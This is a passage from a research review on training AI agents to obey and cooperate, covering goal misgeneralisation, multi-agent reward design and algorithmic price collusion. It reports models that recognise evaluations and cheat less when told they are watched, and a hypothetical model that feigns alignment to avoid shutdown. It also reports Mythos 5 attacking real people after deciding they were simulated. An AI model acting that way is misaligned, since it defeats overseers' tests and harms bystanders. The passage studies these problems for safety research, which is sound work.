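These results support Ngo's hope that a trained disposition can generalise well beyond the situations used in training. They also support his emphasis on variety, because behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster when Kutasov and colleagues added unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to their existing training conversations.

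However, showing a model the right action did little until the examples also gave reasons. The worker in Ngo's scheme gets commands and rewards but no explanation of why it should obey. Claude had also learned from a vast amount of human writing before this training began. An agent trained among simulated planners would need to learn much more before it obeyed people.

### Obedience as a means to something else

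Even perfect obedience in the simulation would not reveal why the agents obey. One commenter on Ngo's post noted that agents might first learn to want survival and resources, then follow instructions only because doing so gets them both. Another imagined agents that obey because they know they will be killed otherwise, and that lose this fear once outside the simulation.

Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped to reduce it by introducing instructions early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the very end. He also repeated that instructions could conflict directly with the agents' first motives. An order to give away food would expose an agent that cares about food above all, because it would keep the food and accept the penalty. But it would not expose an agent that cares about the reward itself, because the designers reward obedience every time, so that agent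 would act the same as a truly obedient one throughout training.

An experiment from DeepMind shows how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in an order that changed from game to game and that it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it could see its past rewards.

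During training, the agent sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, then disappeared at a random moment. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone. It was not directly rewarded for following.

The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. A sensible agent would follow it to the first wrong sphere, notice the penalty and start exploring. This agent kept following and collecting penalties, so it did far worse than an agent moving at random. It still found its way round the obstacles skilfully. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map, which lowered its score much less.

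Shah and colleagues call the first failure goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent in a new situation can still pursue the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that would also have led to good performance in training. The definition does not require the agent to have desires or represent a goal internally. Here, the intended goal was to visit the spheres in the right order, but the agent's behaviour fitted the goal of following its partner.

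The experiment is directly relevant to Ngo's proposal because its world made learning from others valuable, one of the changes he suggested. The agent learned to follow others reliably, but it followed whoever was present. Ngo wants agents to obey the spirit of human instructions, so they would also have to learn whom not to follow.

More varied training can help. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step games, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step games had experienced the stage without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step games. The researchers who built the sphere-visiting agent likewise suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

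But designers have to guess in advance which differences will matter, and some features of the world never change during training. For example, the agents that Ngo and Cannell have in mind would be in a simulation throughout training.

Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case of the problem with two imaginary models, both highly intelligent. A1 does what its designers intend. A2 pursues some other goal, but it knows that people may shut it down if it misbehaves, so it acts exactly as A1 does throughout training. A score based only on behaviour in training would be the same for both.

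Real models have shown a milder version of this ambiguity, one that involved no deception. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two language models with identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.

Making an agent more capable will not necessarily solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that gets better at predicting its world may plan more competently towards the wrong goal. None of this shows how common goal misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, and they call for research on how likely it is in practice. They also suggest examining models' internal workings, since A2's may contain evidence of a plan that its behaviour does not reveal.

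### Agents that suspect a test

A2 behaves well only while it thinks that misbehaviour would be punished, so the risk is greatest if it can tell a test from real use. Today's models often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

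A model can consider that possibility and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96 per cent figure does not measure how much the test results were distorted. A small experiment gives some idea of the effect on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task they tended to cheat on, with and without a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the difference between the two models is large.

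Anthropic's own checks support this. Its investigators looked inside the models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that they found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32, 35 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

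Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During an AISI security test in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify an attack, which suggests that agents unsure whether they are in a simulation won't always behave well on the chance that someone is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes nothing is real.

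Cannell's proposal addresses much of this. Claude learned about computers, AI and safety tests from human text, which an agent raised in a closed world would never have read. The recent findings therefore do not refute him, but they show that his method would require developers to give up human text, the source of much of what today's models can do, at least until the tests were over. To be useful, the agent would eventually have to learn about people, and it would then probably learn where it had grown up. Its kindness would have to survive that discovery, and no test inside the closed world would have covered this.

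Ignorance also gives only partial protection. If developers keep discarding designs that fail in a simbox, they may end up with designs that behave well only there, as happened with Charles Ofria's digital organisms.

### Observations that would support the proposals

Ngo proposed testing agents in unfamiliar simulated worlds, alongside other agents that they had never encountered and that had learned in very different ways. If the agents cooperated, and especially if some obeyed others, he would count this as evidence of safety. Tests on increasingly complex real tasks would follow.

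Researchers could address his worry about humans by training workers entirely under simulated planners and then having a person give the commands, with no further training. The proposal would gain support if the workers obeyed the person about as reliably as they had obeyed the planners. The support would be stronger if this gap in reliability shrank steadily as the variety of planners in training increased, because researchers could then estimate how much variety they need.

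A different experiment could help separate obedience from self-interest. After training, the researchers would stop rewarding obedience, let the agent find this out, and order it to hand over everything it had gathered. An agent that had obeyed only for the reward should start to refuse. The researchers must not train the agent on the outcome, or the experiment would teach it to disobey. A patient agent like A2 might still comply if it expected to gain power later, so researchers would also want evidence from inside the model.

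Shah and colleagues suggest changing features that stayed fixed during training and estimating what share of them lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal. A low share would support both proposals, particularly if people outside the project chose the changes.

To check whether recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, researchers can use peralice's method of running the same scenario with and without a sign that it is a test. Good behaviour should be common in both versions. A small difference between them is not enough, since Fable 5.1 behaved almost the same in both and cheated in more than half of its runs. In a simbox, researchers could tell an agent that has conquered its world that the world is simulated, and see whether it then treats the other inhabitants differently.

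## Robot teams: a reward for each agent and a goal for the group

Engineers usually have one goal for a whole team of robots, but each robot acts on its own observations and its own reward. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) trace harmful emergent behaviour to the gap between the team's goal and the individual rewards.

They start from a global specification, written F*, which describes exactly what the designers want from the whole system. A single agent usually cannot work from F*, because it sees only part of the world and the effect of its actions depends on what the others do. The designers therefore give each agent a local specification, such as a reward for reaching a target. Together these form an approximation, F̂:

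F̂ = F̂₁ and F̂₂ and … and F̂ₙ

Altmann and colleagues use "emergence" for cases where a system meets F̂ but not F*, meaning that every agent does what its own specification requires and the group still fails. This definition is narrower than usual because it leaves out patterns that designers welcome. A second gap can arise during training if an agent learns to meet its local specification only most of the time.

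### Chasing and blocking

Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds, each with two agents. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for every target it reaches. The designers' goal is for the pair to reach all the targets in as few steps as possible.

In the first world, five coins lie along a quarter circle. The left agent is equally far from the top-left coin and the bottom-right one. If it heads for the bottom right, the right agent, which is four steps closer, gets there first. The same thing happens at every later coin, so the right agent collects all five in 20 steps while the left agent trails behind.

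In the second world, each agent has to reach a target in the other agent's room, and there is only one doorway. The agents start equally far from the doorway, so they arrive together and block each other until the program ends the run after 30 steps.

Each agent's behaviour would have been fine if it had been alone. Altmann and colleagues prepared the agents separately and then put them together, as a factory might do with robots from different vendors. The failures occurred both with planners, which calculate a short route on a map, and with learners, which use reinforcement learning. The two kinds needed different repairs:

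| World | Change for planners | Change for learners |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The cost of a step varies by row, which tips the left agent towards the top coin | A coin counts as further away if the other agent is on the path to it |
| Doorway | The cost of a step varies across the grid, which sends one agent on a detour | If both agents are equally far from their targets, one visits an extra target first |

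Altmann and colleagues then tried 20 random layouts with 2 to 12 coins. Both learners and planners went wrong in 15 of them, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average. In the doorway world, the repaired learners finished in 13 steps and the repaired planners in 16.8 on average, though training succeeded in only six of ten attempts. The coin repair for learners can still take effect too late if the agents' paths cross just before a coin.

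These repairs depended on seeing the failures first and knowing F* exactly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know it so well in practice. Other methods still need a correct goal for the group, but they tie each agent's reward to that goal before anyone has seen a failure.

### A reward for what each robot adds

The simplest way to tie each robot's reward to the group's goal is to give every robot the group's score as its reward. A robot then cannot gain by harming the group, but it cannot easily tell whether its own actions helped. Individual rewards make learning faster, but *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022), a review of the field, warns that they can lead to selfish behaviour.

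David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a reward that avoids much of this trade-off. If G is the group's score and z is what all the robots do, robot i receives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without robot i)

This is now usually called the difference reward. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (1999) calls it the "wonderful life" utility, because the formula compares the actual score with the score if the robot "had never existed".

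Suppose three robots can each drive to a near site or a far one, and the group scores one point for each distinct site that any robot reaches. Each robot receives its own reward of 1 point for reaching either site, minus 0.1 for driving to the near site or 0.3 for driving to the far one. Its net reward is therefore 0.9 at the near site and 0.7 at the far site, whatever the other robots do. All three go to the near site, and the group scores 1.

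With the difference reward, each robot instead receives the group's score minus what the group would score without that robot. When all three are at the near site, the group scores 1 and would still score 1 if any one of them were removed, so each robot gets 1 − 1 = 0. If one robot moves to the far site, the group scores 2. Without that robot it would score 1, so the robot's reward rises from 0 to 2 − 1 = 1.

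| Robots at near site | Robots at far site | Group score | Reward for each robot at near site | Reward for each robot at far site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | – | 0 |

Once the robots have split up, none of them can gain by moving again. The cost of driving no longer affects their choices because the group's score, G, does not include it. A designer who cares about fuel would have to subtract that cost from G.

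The method works because the second term, G(z without robot i), does not depend on what robot i does. So when robot i alone changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group's score. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari call rewards aligned in this way "factored" in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. The shared group score is factored too, but the difference reward is usually much easier to learn from, because subtracting the second term removes much of the noise from the other robots' actions. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* makes the same point about 168 simulated agents deciding when to go to a bar that can get overcrowded. With so many agents, the effect of one agent's choice is hard to detect in the shared score.

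Wolpert and colleagues compared the difference reward with the shared reward in a packing problem. Each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and the group tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, groups used an average of 3.3 bins with the difference reward and 7.8 with the shared reward. With the difference reward, 72 per cent of runs came within one bin of the best result, but none did with the shared reward.

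The guarantee holds only if the second term does not depend on robot i's actions, a condition that is easy to miss in a simulation with many steps. Other robots' later positions may depend on what robot i did earlier. If the designer removes robot i from the record but leaves the others where they were, the second term still depends on robot i's actions. This would happen at Altmann and colleagues' doorway, where each agent's path depends on whether the other is in the way. The guarantee in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* does not cover such cases.

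### Stuck at a poor equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. With the difference reward, the three robots are at an equilibrium whenever they occupy both sites, but they may not reach one if they all move at once. If all three start at the near site, each can gain by going to the far one. If they all go, the group still scores 1, and they may all switch back on the next move.

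Taking turns solves this. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, study a large class of problems, including this one, in which agents choose among resources. If agents take turns choosing their best option, they always reach an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

The equilibrium may still be poor. Suppose robot A can go to either site, while robot B can only go to the near site or wait. If A is at the near site and B is waiting, the group scores 1. B would add nothing by joining A, and A would get 1 point at either site, so neither gains by moving. Yet the group would score 2 if A went to the far site and B to the near one.

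Paccagnan and Marden calculated how bad such an equilibrium can be. Let w(j) be the value of having j robots at a site, let w(0) = 0, and let n be the largest number of robots. With the difference reward, the best possible score is at most this many times the score at the worst equilibrium:

1 + the largest value, over j from 1 to n, of min(j, n − j) × [2w(j) − w(j − 1) − w(j + 1)] / w(j)

When a site is worth one point no matter how many robots are at it, w(j) = 1 for every j from 1 to n. The part after the plus sign is then 1 for j = 1 and 0 for larger j, so the total is 2. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least half the best possible score, and the example with A and B achieves exactly half.

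A reward that is less closely aligned with the group's score can have a better worst case. Suppose robots at the same site share its point equally. B would then join A to get half a point, which would not raise the group's score. But A's reward would fall to half a point, so A would leave for the far site to get a full point, ending the poor equilibrium. Equal sharing also has bad equilibria in large teams. The best rule for such problems guarantees about 63 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 50 per cent for the difference reward.

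Equal sharing is a special case of the Shapley value, which is the average of what a participant adds on joining the team, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values to train teams of language-model agents in which a planner directs several workers. A single shared reward could not separate the agents' contributions.

The guarantee of one-half assumes that each extra robot at a site adds no more than the one before. This assumption fails for a heavy box that takes two robots to push. If both robots are elsewhere, neither adds anything by going to the box alone, so staying away is an equilibrium in which the group scores 0.

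Learning is difficult in such tasks because partial cooperation earns nothing. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, give each robot a bonus for exploring in ways that are informative about what the team observes together. To calculate the bonus, they estimate how likely the robot's current and previous observations are, given what its teammates observe, and compare the two. In simulations, teams with this bonus learned faster than teams whose robots each looked for new observations on their own. However, the bonus rewards exploration rather than the group's score, so it lacks a guarantee like the difference reward's.

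### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

Designers often use reward shaping, which means adding bonuses to guide agents towards a distant reward. But agents may pursue the bonuses instead. For example, a robot that gets a point for every step towards a site could walk back and forth and collect points forever.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus in 1999 that prevents this for a single agent. The designer gives each state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher closer to the site. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives

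F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ, the discount factor, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The bonus is positive when the agent moves closer and negative when it moves away. In the sum of discounted bonuses over a whole run, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If every final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent did, so the bonuses can help the agent learn but cannot change which behaviour is best.

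In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extended this to games with many players. They proved that potential-based bonuses leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, and that a bonus of any other form can change them in some games.

Potential-based bonuses don't change which choices are best, so they can't spoil a good reward or correct a bad one. If the three robots are rewarded for reaching any site, no such bonus will make the near site a worse choice for them. Altmann and colleagues' changes to the step penalty worked by making some routes better than others. A potential-based bonus couldn't have done this, because it leaves equally good routes equally good.

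Bonuses can also affect which equilibrium the agents learn. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that they may improve or worsen a team's performance. It adds that the proof requires the same γ in the bonus and in the learning method, and that no proof of optimality covers the deep neural networks that agents commonly use. Its own experiments used a γ of 1.0 for the bonus and mostly 0.95 for learning, but the mismatch apparently had little practical effect. *ARMS* (2026) reports that more exploration helps keep agents from settling too early on poor behaviour.

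*MARS-RA* (2026) still uses the method, turning estimates of each agent's contribution into potentials. These estimates change during training, but an earlier proof by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko covers potentials that change over time.

### Participants with their own preferences

Engineers choose the rewards their robots have, but people, companies and the programs that act for them have preferences that the designer may not know. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which such participants produce a good result while pursuing their own interests.

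The classic Groves mechanism resembles the difference reward because it pays participants according to what they add to the group. Wolpert and colleagues tested a version of it on 100 simulated people choosing music formats. Their own variant compared each person's choice with choosing every format, instead of removing the person from the calculation. The variant did better by a factor of more than 100 even though both rewards were factored, meaning aligned with the group's goal, so alignment alone does not determine how well agents learn.

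Many mechanisms ask participants to report their preferences. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. The simplest example is random serial dictatorship. Participants take turns in a random order, and each gets the highest remaining option on their list, so a false list can't get them anything they like more.

Strategy-proofness guarantees that honesty is a best strategy, but participants may not recognise this. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether language-model agents do. Five agents applied for five places, with full information about everyone's preferences. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besides random serial dictatorship, the researchers tried four other mechanisms:

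- **Deferred acceptance.** Each place provisionally holds the best applicant so far, and rejected applicants try their next choice.
- **Top trading cycles.** Applicants exchange their priorities at different places in closed loops.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.** This variant of deferred acceptance cancels some priorities so that applicants do better overall.
- **The Boston mechanism.** Each acceptance is final at once, so an applicant who wastes a first choice may lose the second as well.

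| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest reports by language-model agents | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | No comparable figure |

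The figures for the two forms of deferred acceptance come from two sets of preferences that an earlier study with people also used. The other comparisons with people are less exact because the instructions differed.

For the first two mechanisms, the agents came closer than people to what the theory assumes. Top trading cycles was the exception. Gemini agents were less honest under it than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which is not strategy-proof, while GPT agents were generally more honest under top trading cycles. Under several mechanisms, GPT agents misreported more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described school or nursery admissions, although the problem was the same.

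If everyone reports honestly, top trading cycles also guarantees an efficient result, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Because agents reported dishonestly, this guarantee did not apply, and in some of the job-market tests fewer than half of the results were efficient.

Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the more complicated rules or overthought them. The agents sometimes named the mechanisms and their best strategies, although the prompts did not. Their honesty may therefore depend partly on having read about these mechanisms in training, so a newly invented mechanism may not produce similar results.

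The mechanisms were still useful. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86 per cent of trials in every setting, compared with at most 60 per cent when the agents negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs. A result is stable if no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they got.

### A correct score and a workable plan

The difference reward pays each robot for what it adds to whatever score the designer writes down, even a faulty one like the speed score that rewarded Karl Sims's creatures for falling over. The designer of the three robots may want them to guard the two sites, but a robot can touch a site, drive away and still earn its point. Potential-based bonuses would leave this error in place, and mechanism design also relies on its designer to choose the right properties.

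Even with a correct score, finding the best plan for a team can be extremely hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied teams whose members share one reward but each see only part of the world. One planner works out instructions for the whole team in advance, and each member then acts on its own observations. The paper gives the example of two robots that push a box together but can't communicate all the time.

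A robot's instructions must cover every sequence of observations it might have. With two possible observations at each step, there are 2,046 different sequences of one to ten observations. If the robot can take either of two actions after each sequence, it alone has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible plans, or about 10⁶¹⁶. A robot working alone can often avoid checking every plan by tracking how likely each state of the world is and choosing the best action given those probabilities. In a team, those probabilities are not enough, because each robot's best action also depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they have seen.

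Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more robots when the number of steps is limited. The proof turns a puzzle about tiling a huge square board into a problem for two robots:

1. The environment picks two positions on the board at random and shows one to each robot.
2. Each robot names a tile for its position, without knowing the other's position.
3. The robots lose a point if the two tiles break the rules. For example, they must name the same tile for the same position, and tiles for neighbouring positions must fit together.

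The robots are guaranteed never to lose a point only if their instructions describe a correct tiling of the entire board. A few binary digits can specify a position on the board, so a small planning problem can contain a very large tiling puzzle.

So no method can solve all such problems in a time that grows only as a polynomial of their size, such as its square or cube. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. Efficient methods do exist for a single robot that sees everything. With no limit on the number of steps, the team's problem is undecidable, like the general questions about the Game of Life.

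These results concern the worst case, so engineers can still solve small problems exactly or find good plans for large ones. But engineers often cannot know how far a good plan is from the best one, or whether it will still work when the robots meet unfamiliar partners.

### Agents that search for failures

Engineers can also test a finished team by automating the search for failures. In *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (2006), Kidney and Denzinger used learning agents to test a team of two robots that students had programmed for ARES 2, a simulation of a city after an earthquake. Robots dig survivors out of the rubble, and some pieces of rubble need several robots digging at once.

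Kidney and Denzinger added two tester agents to the same city. Each followed a fixed list of actions for 50 rounds. An evolutionary search improved the lists over ten generations of seven pairs each. A hostile search favoured the pairs that kept the students' score low, and some of its changes targeted the actions just before the students' team scored.

They also ran a friendly search for testers that raised the students' score, and tried the students' team alongside a copy of itself.

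| World | Team alone | With a copy of itself | With friendly testers | With hostile testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Designed 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Designed 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

In the first and third designed worlds, the hostile testers caused a low score and also changed how the students' robots behaved. When a tester came near, the robots did not try to free survivors whom they could have dug out alone. After a while the robots stopped doing anything, although they still had time and energy. Kidney and Denzinger discovered this by examining the runs that the search had picked out.

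This kind of testing requires much less of the designer than writing a complete specification, because it only needs a measure that falls when something goes wrong. A successful search also produces a run that the students can replay to find the fault.

In the second designed world, the hostile search failed to lower the score, which stayed at the 4 points the team earned when working alone. A search took about five hours at roughly 200 seconds per run, so the result covers only the testers tried in some 90 runs. Even with only five possible actions each, two testers could act in about 10⁷⁰ different ways over 50 rounds, so more harmful lists of actions may exist. Testers that react to the students' robots might find weaknesses that fixed lists cannot. The search would also tend to miss bad behaviour that did not lower the score.

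A search that finds no fault is stronger evidence that none exists if the same method has found similar faults elsewhere, as it had in the other two designed worlds. Engineers can test the method directly by planting a known fault in the robots and seeing whether the search finds it.

To estimate how often the team fails with ordinary partners, engineers need a set of random runs separate from the evolutionary search. If 90 randomly chosen ordinary runs all went well, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3.3 per cent of such runs fail. This calculation does not apply to the search's own runs, even if none of them fail, because the search deliberately looks for unusual partners and each generation depends on the one before.

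## Pricing programs: high prices that nobody programmed

Designers of a robot team want its members to work together, but competition authorities want rival firms to set their prices independently, so that customers can turn to whichever is cheapest. Many firms now leave pricing to software, and economists have used simulations to test whether programs that each pursue their own firm's profit will compete.

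### Two programs in one market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar but not identical products. In each round both firms set a price at the same time, and customers buy one product, the other or neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

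Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. A firm can choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, about 1.47, the firms are at a Nash equilibrium for a single round. At the monopoly price, about 1.93, their joint profit is as high as possible. The formula gives these profits:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
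|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Both firms earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive one, but each can gain for one round by undercutting the other. Most of the dilemmas in the apple-picking game Gathering had the same structure.

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a program that uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of the two previous prices and its own next price, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates how much profit that next price will bring from now on, with later profit counting for less. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

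new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best entry for the next round)

In round t, the program picks a price at random with probability e^(−0.000004t), and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry. The probability of a random pick falls to about 14 per cent after 500,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million.

Each program's stated objective was its own firm's profit. Calvano and colleagues did not instruct the programs to cooperate, let them exchange messages or tell them anything about demand. They ran 1,000 sessions and ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They then calculated the profit gain:

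Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means competitive profit and a gain of 1 means monopoly profit. The average was 0.85, or about 0.32 per firm in each round. When Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, the average gain stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. Changes to the market, or to the weight on later profit, mattered more:

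| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's costs fall from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Under 0.60 |
| Weight on later profit falls from 0.95 to 0.35 | 0.16 |

### The forced price cut

High prices may mean that the programs have failed to learn to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore reserve the word "collusion" for prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing any firm that undercuts. To test for punishment, they waited until the programs' behaviour had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and watched how the other responded.

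When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, and one cut its price by any amount, the other dropped its own price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

Calvano and colleagues also trained programs that could not use threats, because some had no memory of earlier prices and others gave little weight to later profit. Both kinds set prices close to the competitive level. The researchers concluded that the original programs had learned real collusion by trial and error.

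### What a program learns from a round

If a firm charges $7 while its rival charges $8, a program like Calvano and colleagues' learns only what $7 earned. A program given the rival's price and information about how customers respond could also calculate what $6, or any other price, would have earned. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares these two ways of learning.

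In the main market, two firms sell identical goods and customers buy from the cheaper one. Each unit costs the firms 2 and nobody will pay more than 10, so the monopoly price is 10 and the competitive price is just above 2. In the first version, the programs don't remember earlier prices and ignore later profit, so threats cannot affect the prices they set.

Programs that updated the entry for every price settled at 2.03 or 2.13 in all 1,000 runs, while those that updated only the entry for the price they had charged settled at a median of 8.39 and never below 4.65.

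These high prices begin with a coincidence:

1. Every entry starts higher than any profit a firm can make. Whatever price a program charges, the entry for it falls, and the program moves on to another.
2. Eventually both programs happen to charge the same high price, say 8. They share the customers, and each earns 3.
3. If 3 is more than any other entry in either table, both programs keep charging 8.
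4. At 7.90, a firm would take all the customers and earn 5.90. But the entry for 7.90 is too low, because the program last tried that price when its rival was cheaper. The program never tries it again, so the entry stays wrong.

Asker and colleagues then tried ways of learning between these two extremes, and repeated the comparison with programs that remember the last prices and give later profit a weight of 0.95:

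| What the program learns from | Final price, no weight on later profit | Final price, weight of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The price it charged | Median 8.39 | Median 10.00 |
| The price it charged, with random exploration | Medians from 8.03 down to 4.15 | Median 9.58 |
| The price it charged, and the fact that demand does not rise with price | Between 2.03 and 3.84 | Median 7.50 |
| Every possible price | 2.03 or 2.13 | Median 6.25 |

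Random exploration lowered the median price, but some runs ended at 10 even with the most exploration. Giving the programs the basic fact about demand worked better because they could then correct entries for prices they had not charged.

Asker and colleagues also proved that programs that learn about every price each round, including those they did not charge, and ignore later profit can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, which in this market means a competitive price. This guarantee no longer holds once programs give weight to later profit. A program can calculate what another price would have earned this round, but not how its rival would have reacted afterwards, so part of its estimate for that price remains untested.

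### Threats or untested habits

Since prices can stay high without threats, the programs in Calvano and colleagues' market may not have been using threats either. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) reduced the choice to two prices, competitive and monopoly. A program then has only 16 strategies, compared with more than 10²⁶⁴ with 15 prices, so researchers can examine every pair of strategies. Den Boer and colleagues found that the programs did not systematically learn collusive strategies, and that a substantial share of the high prices came from strategies without reward and punishment. They also showed that such strategies can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced price cut.

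Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin had already criticised the forced cut as evidence. According to den Boer and colleagues, the pair suggested that insufficient exploration was one cause of these "seemingly collusive outcomes". The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a later study in which Q-learning programs with enough random exploration did not collude. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, however, the profit gain tended to be largest when exploration was extensive, and fell only when it was excessive. More exploration therefore does not reliably prevent collusion, and its effect may depend largely on whether it fades away before the programs settle.

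In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) report the most thorough check so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The other program lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was not profitable in 92 per cent of them, so they reproduced the original result.

They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which can only help its rival. In 960 pairs the rival responded by lowering its price, much as it had after a cut. This response does not distinguish a friendly move from a hostile one, although a strict rule might punish any departure from the usual price.

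With learning off, the last two prices determine the next two, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could trace the outcome from all 225 possible pairs. In 89 per cent of cases, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle, so these programs would return to their old prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92 per cent of their sessions, and described it as restarting cooperation. But even programs with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, so a return to high prices is weak evidence of a threat.

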